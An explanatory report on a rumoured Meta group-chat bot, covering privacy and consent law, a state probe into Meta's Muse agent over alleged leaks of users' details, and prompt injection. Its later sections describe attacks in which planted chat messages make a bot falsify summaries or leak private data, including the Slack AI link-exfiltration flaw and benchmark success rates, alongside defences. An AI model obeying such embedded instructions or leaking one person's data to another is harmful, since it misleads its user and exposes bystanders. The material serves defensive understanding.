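If Kai is an Instagram feature, as the limited evidence suggests, Meta doesn't need Private Processing to run it. Instagram's servers can already read the group's messages, so an ordinary server could search the whole history and pass the relevant parts to a model. This would be cheaper and simpler for Meta than Private Processing, and the search wouldn't be limited by what a phone can do.

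Meta could still choose to use Private Processing for Kai. The white paper mentions possible future products, and Incognito Chat uses the system in both WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. No source shows which arrangement Meta planned for Kai.

| Possible arrangement | Can Meta read the group's messages? | Can Meta read Eli's question and the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, ordinary server | Yes | Yes |
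| Instagram, Private Processing | Yes | Not by design |
| Instagram, model on the phone | Yes | Not unless the app sends them |
| WhatsApp, Private Processing | Not by design | Not by design |

On Instagram, Private Processing would protect much less than it does on WhatsApp. It could hide what Eli asked the bot, which may be more sensitive than anything in the chat. If Eli asked, "Is Ben annoyed with me?", the question would reveal a worry that Eli hadn't shared with the group. But Meta could still read the group's own messages through Instagram itself.

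Meta can read these messages, but its employees don't necessarily do so, and the company doesn't necessarily use them for every purpose it could. On an ordinary server, the limits would come from Meta's policies, its internal controls and the law. Eli's phone couldn't check those limits before sending a question.

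## What Meta may do with the data, and the other members' consent

The bot has to read messages from Ana and Chloe to tell Eli where dinner is on Friday. Neither of them asked the bot anything, and they won't find out that Eli did, because the panel is private. Eli has accepted Meta's terms for using the bot, but it is much less clear whether Eli can accept them on behalf of four friends.

Meta has published no terms for Kai. Its general rules cover "AI at Meta", the company's name for its generative AI features, which would almost certainly include Kai.

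### Training on private messages

Meta's main promise about training, in *Privacy Matters* (2023, revised November 2025), is that it doesn't train its AI on the content of people's private messages with friends and family unless the user or "someone in the chat chooses to share those messages with our AIs". So if Eli shares the dinner messages, the promise no longer covers them, even if Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would all have refused.

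On its page about training data, Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source, though it doesn't necessarily train on every message somebody shares. Meta acknowledges that these interactions may include names and other personal details, and says it removes identifying details from "certain data", without specifying which.

The privacy policy that took effect on 16 December 2025 is more explicit about other people's messages. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms, has a copy. Under this policy, Meta collects prompts, including messages that "you or others share with or send to AI at Meta", and the AI's responses. Meta also collects information about a person when someone else gives its AI that person's messages. Meta can therefore collect Ana's invitation as information about her, even though only Eli used the bot. In some cases Meta's staff or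 contractors may review users' information by hand.

Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that the purposes for which Instagram may use AI interactions under its new policy include safety, research, improving Meta's products and sharing information with others, including law enforcement. Instagram also removed a statement that it wouldn't share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had included them in a message to the AI. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 23 July, has since added details about AI agents and personalised AI, so some of the December wording may be out of date.

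Members who object to training have few options. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out. According to a copy of Meta's objection form, an objection covers a person's public information and their own interactions with the company's AI. Meta may still process information about people who object, for instance if someone else mentions them in a public post. That example involves a public post, so it's unclear what happens to Ana's messages when Eli shares them privately.

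Axios reported that Meta doesn't use deleted AI conversations for future training, so deleting the conversation would help. Only Eli could do that, because Ana doesn't know about the conversation.

In late 2025 a rumour spread that Meta was about to mine everyone's direct messages. A Meta spokesperson told the fact-checking site Snopes that the policy change "isn't about DMs at all", according to Social Media Today. That is accurate for a chat in which nobody uses AI. But the spokesperson repeated the exception for messages that someone in the chat shares with Meta's AI, and a side panel is designed for that kind of sharing.

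### Advertising and recommendations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. If Eli asked the bot which portable speaker to buy, Eli might start seeing ads for speakers.

Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. But the December 2025 policy lets Meta use such information to personalise other things, such as recommended posts, if the user chose to provide it. Truță also warns that AI systems can infer sensitive traits from conversations that seem harmless.

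The group's messages can reveal other people's interests as well as Eli's. Suppose Chloe had written about looking for a new flat, and the bot read that message while answering Eli. The policy lists AI interactions, inferences about a user and information about the user's friends among the things that influence ads. In one of its examples, a woman sees an ad for an art fair because her friend liked the fair's account. This wording is broad enough to let Meta use Chloe's message to choose ads for either of them, but Meta hasn't said that it targets ads at people based on messages a friend shared with its AI.

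Users can adjust their ads in a menu, but 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups complained that Meta offered no basic way to opt out of having AI conversations used for ads. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reports that they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate and suspend the practice. They argued that the FTC could act under a 2019 consent decree with Meta and under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither Meta nor the FTC immediately answered Gizmodo's request for comment.

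Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and didn't name the exceptions. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that they were the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta hoped to extend the change everywhere "soon", so the list may be shorter now. The exemption doesn't cover training. Meta began using Europeans' conversations with its AI for training in May 2025, although they can object.

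On WhatsApp, what Meta may do with a member's question to its AI depends on how they ask it. Side Chat runs on Private Processing, so Meta shouldn't be able to read the messages or the question. WABetaInfo points out that questions to "@Meta AI" in a chat don't have this protection. Meta says it won't use those questions to personalise Instagram or Facebook unless the user has linked their WhatsApp account to their accounts there through Meta's Accounts Center.

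### What is unclear about a panel on Instagram

The table shows how these rules apply to an Instagram panel that runs on Meta's ordinary servers, if the relevant parts of the December 2025 policy are still in force.

| Text | May Meta train on it? | May it influence ads? |
|---|---|---|
| Group messages that nobody shares with an AI | No, according to Meta | Not under the December 2025 change |
| Eli's question | Yes | Yes, in most regions |
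| Group messages the bot reads to answer Eli | Probably, because Eli shared them | Unclear |
| The bot's answer | Probably | Probably, in most regions |

It is unclear, first, what counts as choosing to share the group's messages. When Eli tags a bot, Eli writes the message it receives, and in *Privacy Matters* Meta described Meta AI as reading only the group messages that invoke it. A panel that answers from the group's history has to read other messages too. Eli types a few words, the software selects the messages, and Eli may never learn which ones.

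Meta could argue that anyone who asks a bot about a chat is choosing to share the chat. A member could reply that Eli only wanted to know where to go on Friday and never agreed to share years of messages. An Instagram notice promoting chat summaries told users that anyone in a chat could share its messages with Meta AI, which suggests that Meta takes the first view.

What Meta keeps after the bot answers also matters. A model can use Ana's invitation to answer Eli's question about dinner without storing anything, as Side Chat reportedly does. Meta could promise the same for a side panel on Instagram, or it could keep Eli's question and discard the group's messages. It hasn't announced either arrangement.

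Even if Meta discarded the messages, the bot's answer would still repeat what the group wrote. If the bot says "Dev asked you to bring the speaker," Meta may collect that sentence as an AI response, even though the information came from Dev. To protect the other members fully, Meta would have to apply the same limits to answers and summaries as to the messages behind them.

### Settings that keep the bot out

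In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that applies to one chat at a time. When it's on, members can't export the chat, their phones don't automatically save its photos and videos, and they can't use its messages with Meta's AI features. This switches off Side Chat for everyone in the group, including members who want to use it.

It appears that any one member can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy. WABetaInfo writes of "someone" turning it on and doesn't mention a vote. WhatsApp normally lets every member change a group's settings unless the administrators restrict this to themselves, and Advanced Chat Privacy seems to follow the same rule. Ana could then turn it on, and Eli could turn it off again.

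The setting is off by default, so Side Chat can be used even in a group where nobody has heard of the setting. Leaving it off is weak evidence of consent, since Ana may not have known it existed.

WhatsApp could instead have the bot skip the messages of any member who objects. That would respect Ana's wishes without taking the bot away from Eli, but it would make the answers worse. Without Ana's two messages, the bot would see Chloe's suggestion of the noodle bar and Ben's "sure", but nothing about the time, and it might present the plan as complete. It would at least need to warn Eli that some messages were missing.

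Disappearing messages also switch off Side Chat, but they don't suit a group that wants to keep its history. Neither setting stops Eli from copying messages into another chatbot by hand.

Instagram has no known equivalent. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users couldn't deactivate Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook or Threads. A viral post had recommended a Meta form for opting out, but PolitiFact found that the form only lets people report AI answers containing someone's personal information. If Kai came to Instagram and couldn't be deactivated either, Ana would have to ask the friends not to use it, leave the group or persuade everyone to move to another app.

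### European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for using somebody's personal data. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so Eli can probably ask about dinner without breaking it. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the tool, so Meta would need its own legal basis for using Ana's messages.

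Whether Meta has a legal basis for using Ana's messages depends on what it does with them. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's interest in personalised advertising didn't override the rights of users who hadn't consented. By that reasoning, Meta would need Ana's consent to use her messages to choose ads, and Eli's consent wouldn't be enough.

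Meta has had more success with training. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne rejected a consumer group's attempt to stop the company from training on public posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public. Meta couldn't argue that messages in a private group are already public.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages and has covered messaging apps since December 2020. It requires member states to prohibit outsiders from storing or monitoring communications without "the consent of the users concerned". The plural "users" suggests that everyone in the conversation must agree, which would be a serious obstacle for a bot that one member can use in private.

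In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities suggested a way around this obstacle in a joint opinion on a planned replacement for the directive. They recommended that one user's consent be enough for services the user requests for personal use, and their examples included virtual assistants, translation and keyword search. The provider couldn't use the messages for other purposes. Under that rule, the bot could tell Eli about the noodle bar, but Meta couldn't train on the chat or use it to choose ads. The European Commission abandoned the planned replacement in 2025, so the recommendation never became law.

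### American wiretap laws

Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent to an interception is usually enough, and Eli could give it. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. California also lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, which could add up to an enormous sum for a service with millions of users.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over Gmail. Google selected ads by scanning emails, including those from people who had no Gmail account. Google argued that anyone who writes to a Gmail user implicitly consents to the scanning. In September 2013 Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed. Koh later refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a single class, because some people might have known about the scanning and agreed to it. Google stopped scanning Gmail to personalise ads in 2017.

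Facebook faced a similar lawsuit over its own messaging service. Users alleged that it scanned private messages for web links and counted the links as "likes" for the linked pages. In December 2014, a judge let the main wiretap claims proceed. Facebook settled in 2017, paying users no damages but agreeing to publish a short explanation of how it handled links.

Meta would have better defences for a bot on Instagram. Everyone in an Instagram chat has accepted Meta's terms, whereas many people who wrote to Gmail users had no agreement with Google. Since December 2025, those terms have also included a warning that other people can share a user's messages with Meta's AI. A court would still have to decide whether a passage in a long policy amounts to consent.

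Timing also helps Meta, because the bot would usually read Eli's chat after the messages had arrived. Federal courts in California have held that an interception must take place while the message is in transit. A separate federal law lets a recipient authorise access to stored messages. Meta would face greater legal risk if the bot processed every new message to keep a running summary.

Courts have also not settled whether the company behind an AI tool counts as an outsider to the conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a lawsuit about an AI tool for customer service calls, a federal judge in California let the case proceed in February 2025. The judge reasoned that Google could be an eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Other judges have asked whether the company actually used the conversations that way.

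In August 2025 a plaintiff sued Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker, alleging that it recorded people who had never signed up and used the recordings to train its AI. If courts follow the reasoning in *Ambriz*, Private Processing would strengthen Meta's legal position on WhatsApp, because Meta could argue that it can't reuse the messages.

Meta can also argue, as it does in its policy, that anyone who receives a message can share it elsewhere. But the panel could pass a long history to a company that may train on it, while a friend usually passes on one message to one person.

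### The Montana investigation

On 23 November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that several states were investigating Muse, Meta's AI agent. The investigation follows press reports that Muse compiles profiles of users and may reveal one person's details, such as a bank balance, to another. These are allegations, and Knudsen's office is still gathering evidence.

MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) summarises a press release from the Montana attorney general's office. Montana has sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which is a formal request for documents. Attorneys general use these demands before deciding whether to sue. Montana is asking how Meta uses data from Muse users, how minors use Muse and how well age verification works. It is also asking about any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the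 user's life". Meta has 30 days to respond. The release doesn't name the other states.

96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) describes the profiles as covering people who don't use Muse, including friends and family. It also mentions allegations that Muse may read emails and text messages without permission and that private details may have spread between accounts through shared chat links.

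Neither article includes a response from Meta to the investigation. Constantin noted that before the announcement, the company had called the reported mishaps isolated and said many were hallucinations. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described posts by employees concerned that Muse "could be" mixing up conversations between accounts. Those posts are grounds for an investigation but don't prove that Muse exposed anyone's real data.

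The request about profiles has the most bearing on Kai. An assistant that reads someone's messages inevitably learns about the people who wrote them. In the Signal case, Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister, who didn't need to use Muse for this to happen. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published in October 2026 by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. The user's friends have even less reason to assume that Muse acts in theirs.

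Nobody has reported that Kai would build profiles, and it could answer questions about a chat without them. But a bot that remembered its earlier answers about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev could gradually build up something similar.

### What people think about it

Surveys have mostly covered AI and personal data in general, rather than bots that read shared chats. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 American adults in May 2023. Among those who had heard of AI, 81% expected companies to use personal information in ways people wouldn't be comfortable with, and 62% expected uses that could make life easier, so many must have expected both.

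In June 2025 the market research company GfK surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data to train AI. The privacy group noyb, which has filed many complaints against Meta, commissioned the survey. The survey was about users' own data, so it doesn't show whether they would mind a friend sharing a group chat.

Research on smart speakers is more relevant, because these devices can record guests as well as their owners. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept their recordings permanently. The owners didn't consider their own recordings especially sensitive but were more protective of recordings of other people, such as children and guests. They also strongly opposed the use of their data for advertising.

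The small sample included the owners but not their guests. If people in group chats feel the same way, many might accept Meta keeping their own questions but object to it keeping their friends' messages. A panel that stored the question and discarded everything the other members wrote would come close to meeting that preference, provided Meta handled the panel's answers with the same care.

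## Messages written to mislead the bot

A member of a group chat can mislead the bot on purpose. Suppose Ben, as a prank, posts a message in the dinner chat telling any AI to leave Chloe's objection out of its summary. Ana, Chloe and Dev see the message and ignore it. Eli comes back online and asks the bot about Friday. If the bot follows Ben's message, it tells Eli that dinner is at Luca's at 7, and Eli goes to a closed restaurant.

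This trick is called prompt injection. Someone places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instruction arrives in outside content whose source has no legitimate authority over the system. In Eli's panel, only Eli should be able to direct the bot. The bot should treat Ben's message as something to report on, like the other messages in the chat.

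### Why a model may follow a message

The model receives its standing instructions, Eli's question and the group's messages together as text. Developers can mark where the messages begin and end, and tell the model to treat everything in between as content, not as instructions. GitHub Next's *Canary*, a description of a safety filter for AI agents, calls this helpful but not dependable, because the rule is in the same context window as the text it is meant to restrain. A long context can weaken the rule, and a hostile message may override it by being more recent, more specific or more persuasive.

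Friends give each other instructions all the time, so deleting every message that contains one wouldn't work. Eli needs to hear about Dev's request for the speaker, for example. A harder case would be a message from Ana saying "nobody tell Eli about the cake". Ignoring it might spoil a surprise, but a bot that obeyed such requests would also let Ben hide Chloe's objection.

A member could forward a long text from a website without noticing an instruction for AI in the middle. In a big neighbourhood group, where many members are strangers, someone might also post one deliberately. The message can take effect months later if the bot's search retrieves it for a new question.

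### From a wrong answer to an unwanted action

The possible damage depends on what the bot can do. A bot that only answers questions can give Eli a false account, and Chloe can't correct it because she never sees the answer. If the bot also drafts replies, Eli might repeat the false account to the group under Eli's own name.

Web search adds a way for information to leave the chat. An instruction hidden in a forwarded text could tell the bot to include Chloe's address in a search query. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that recovery tools can restore files but can't undo a disclosure.

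An agent with connected apps can also act on an instruction, for instance by sending an email or filling in a form.

| Product | Documented abilities that matter here | What a misleading message might cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kai, as seen in February 2026 | Answers from the chat, drafts replies | A false account or a misleading draft |
| Side Chat | The same, plus web search | Also a search query containing details from the chat |
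| Muse | Browses the web, fills in forms, sends email, uses connected apps | Also an action the user didn't want |

Kai belongs at the mildest end of this scale, judging by the functions Social Media Today described. However, Amonimo reported that Kai could look up products, which might mean that it sends queries outside the chat. If so, it belongs at the same level as Side Chat.

Even with Private Processing's limits, Side Chat's searches could include an address and a phone number. But the queries go to Meta and a search company, so whoever wrote the hidden instruction wouldn't automatically receive them.

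Muse can do the most damage, although it is supposed to get the user's approval before it sends anything. It is still unclear whether Muse can read group chats on Instagram. If it can't, a message like Ben's would have to reach it another way, such as by email or on a web page.

### A repaired flaw in Slack's assistant

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that a member of a Slack workspace could use Slack's AI assistant to get at private messages. The attacker would post an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asked the assistant about something in a private channel, the assistant would read both messages and follow the instruction. Its answer would include a link that sent the private information to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

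The attacker didn't need access to the private channel, and the assistant didn't need to send anything itself. So even a bot that only answers questions can leak information if its answers contain clickable links. The answer also cited the colleague's private message but not the attacker's, which made the attack hard to trace.

Slack first told PromptArmor's researchers that the assistant was working as intended, because every member can search public channels. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

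### How often such attacks succeed

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) report the test most relevant to group chats. They set up OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, on a real server with test accounts for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and a wallet holding a little cryptocurrency. They used 169 attacks meant to make the agent do one of five harmful things, such as forwarding a summary of private emails or transferring money. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

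| Where the instruction was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Document on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code package | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
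| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Much of the group-chat result comes from how OpenClaw handled messages, which makes it less alarming for Kai than it looks. The default settings let any member of the group address the agent, so the attackers tagged it and told it what to do. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed these messages to the model with the same label as the owner's messages, so the model could mistake a stranger's message for an order from the owner. Emails and documents had a different label that marked them as results from a tool.

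A private panel can avoid this mistake, because only Eli types into it and the software can label everything else as material. In that case, the rows for emails and documents, which range from 0% to 50%, are a better guide. If the software labeled Ben's messages the same way as Eli's questions, the first row would be more relevant.

Meta has published much lower rates for its own models. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers the model that powered Meta AI at the time. On AgentDojo, a test in which an agent works with simulated tools, attacks succeeded on the first attempt 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9% for Muse Spark 1.0. On a test from the security company Gray Swan, the rate fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better on both tests, with 0.5% and 0.1%. Meta tested the models without outside defences, so the resistance came from the models themselves.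 It acknowledged that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the best models in some situations, such as when the attacker's instruction was in a file.

These rates don't predict how a bot would do in a group chat. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 3.3% of the time on AgentDojo and 1.0% on Gray Swan's test, but 29.6% of the time in *LivePI*. The failure rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of attacks and the software around the model.

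An attacker can also try more than once. Gray Swan's test grew out of a public competition, described in 2025, in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. If each attempt on Muse Spark 1.1 had an independent 0.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one. Friends would also notice 100 strange messages in their chat, though members of a large group might not.

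These tests focus mainly on leaks and harmful actions. None separately reports how often messages make a bot leave something out of a summary, which is the main risk for a bot like Kai.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to train the model to ignore embedded instructions. Developers show it texts that contain them and reward answers that stick to the user's request. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used general examples to train an open model called Meta SecAlign, and found that the protection carried over to tasks it hadn't seen in training, such as using tools and browsing the web. They present the result as a trade-off between security and usefulness. A model trained too strictly might ignore instructions it should follow, or overlook Dev's request because it is phrased as an instruction. Training also makes these attacks succeed less often, but some still work.

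Developers can also separate reading from acting. The Main Thread's *Guardrails and Safety Layers for LLM Applications* describes a design in which one model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A second model can use tools but sees only the user's request and the first model's summary. This requires an extra model call, and the summary may omit details the second model needs. The design makes an unwanted email less likely, but it doesn't help Eli if the first model leaves Chloe's objection out of the summary.

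Asking for confirmation has a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter for suspicious text with fixed rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this cut the attacks' success rate from 27.2% to 0%. On harmless tasks, it sent only 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. But they wrote some of the rules for these attacks and tested only one model, so the defence might do worse against other attacks or with other models. The rules also check only tool calls, and a bot can give a false summary without making one.

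Confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve. The UT Austin slides list as a common misunderstanding the idea that a permission prompt prevents harm "as long as one is shown". Someone who sees ten prompts a day may tap "yes" without reading them. Red Hat's *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions* recommends that tools also check whether an action is authorised, rather than leaving the decision to the model.

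Limiting the bot's outside access is simpler. A bot without web search can't put Chloe's address in a query, and an app that removes links from answers would block the route used in the Slack attack. But the bot then couldn't check whether the noodle bar takes cards or give Eli a link to its menu.

The best defence against a false account of the conversation is to link answers to their source messages, because Eli can read on from the linked message to Chloe's objection. The links can leave out the message that caused the trouble, as they did in the Slack case, which is another reason to show the surrounding conversation. The app could also warn Eli that one of the messages appears to address an AI. Either way, Eli has to do some of the reading that the summary was meant to save.

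### What Meta has published about its defences

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the first Muse Spark, like many competing models, was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. Meta offers other developers a free detector for such attacks, Llama Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page describes versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The smaller one is meant for English text and stops slightly fewer attacks. *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes LlamaFirewall, a free Meta system that combines such a detector with a check on whether an agent is still pursuing its user's goal.

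The most detailed account concerns Muse. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but designed the rest of the system assuming an attack might still get through. Muse runs in an isolated part of its virtual machine and never sees the user's real passwords. Separate models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs for injection attempts, among other things. A component called Sentinel, which Muse can't override, checks every interaction with the outside world.

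Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. In tests before the launch, though, prompt injection sometimes got past Muse's guardrails, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported a more serious flaw in the isolation of the virtual machine, which could have exposed internal Meta databases. Meta fixed it shortly before launch.

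In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a stronger model that would soon power parts of Muse and that "checks in before taking important actions". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta trained the model not to share private information without permission, and that Meta recommends having a person confirm any action that can't be undone. Meta promised a fuller safety report.

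Most of these protections would matter less for Kai, because they limit what an agent can do outside the conversation. A summary that omits Chloe's objection goes only to Eli, so a check like Sentinel would have no outside action to block. The models that inspect Muse's input are more relevant, since a similar filter could catch Ben's message before the bot read it. Meta hasn't said whether Kai would have such a filter.
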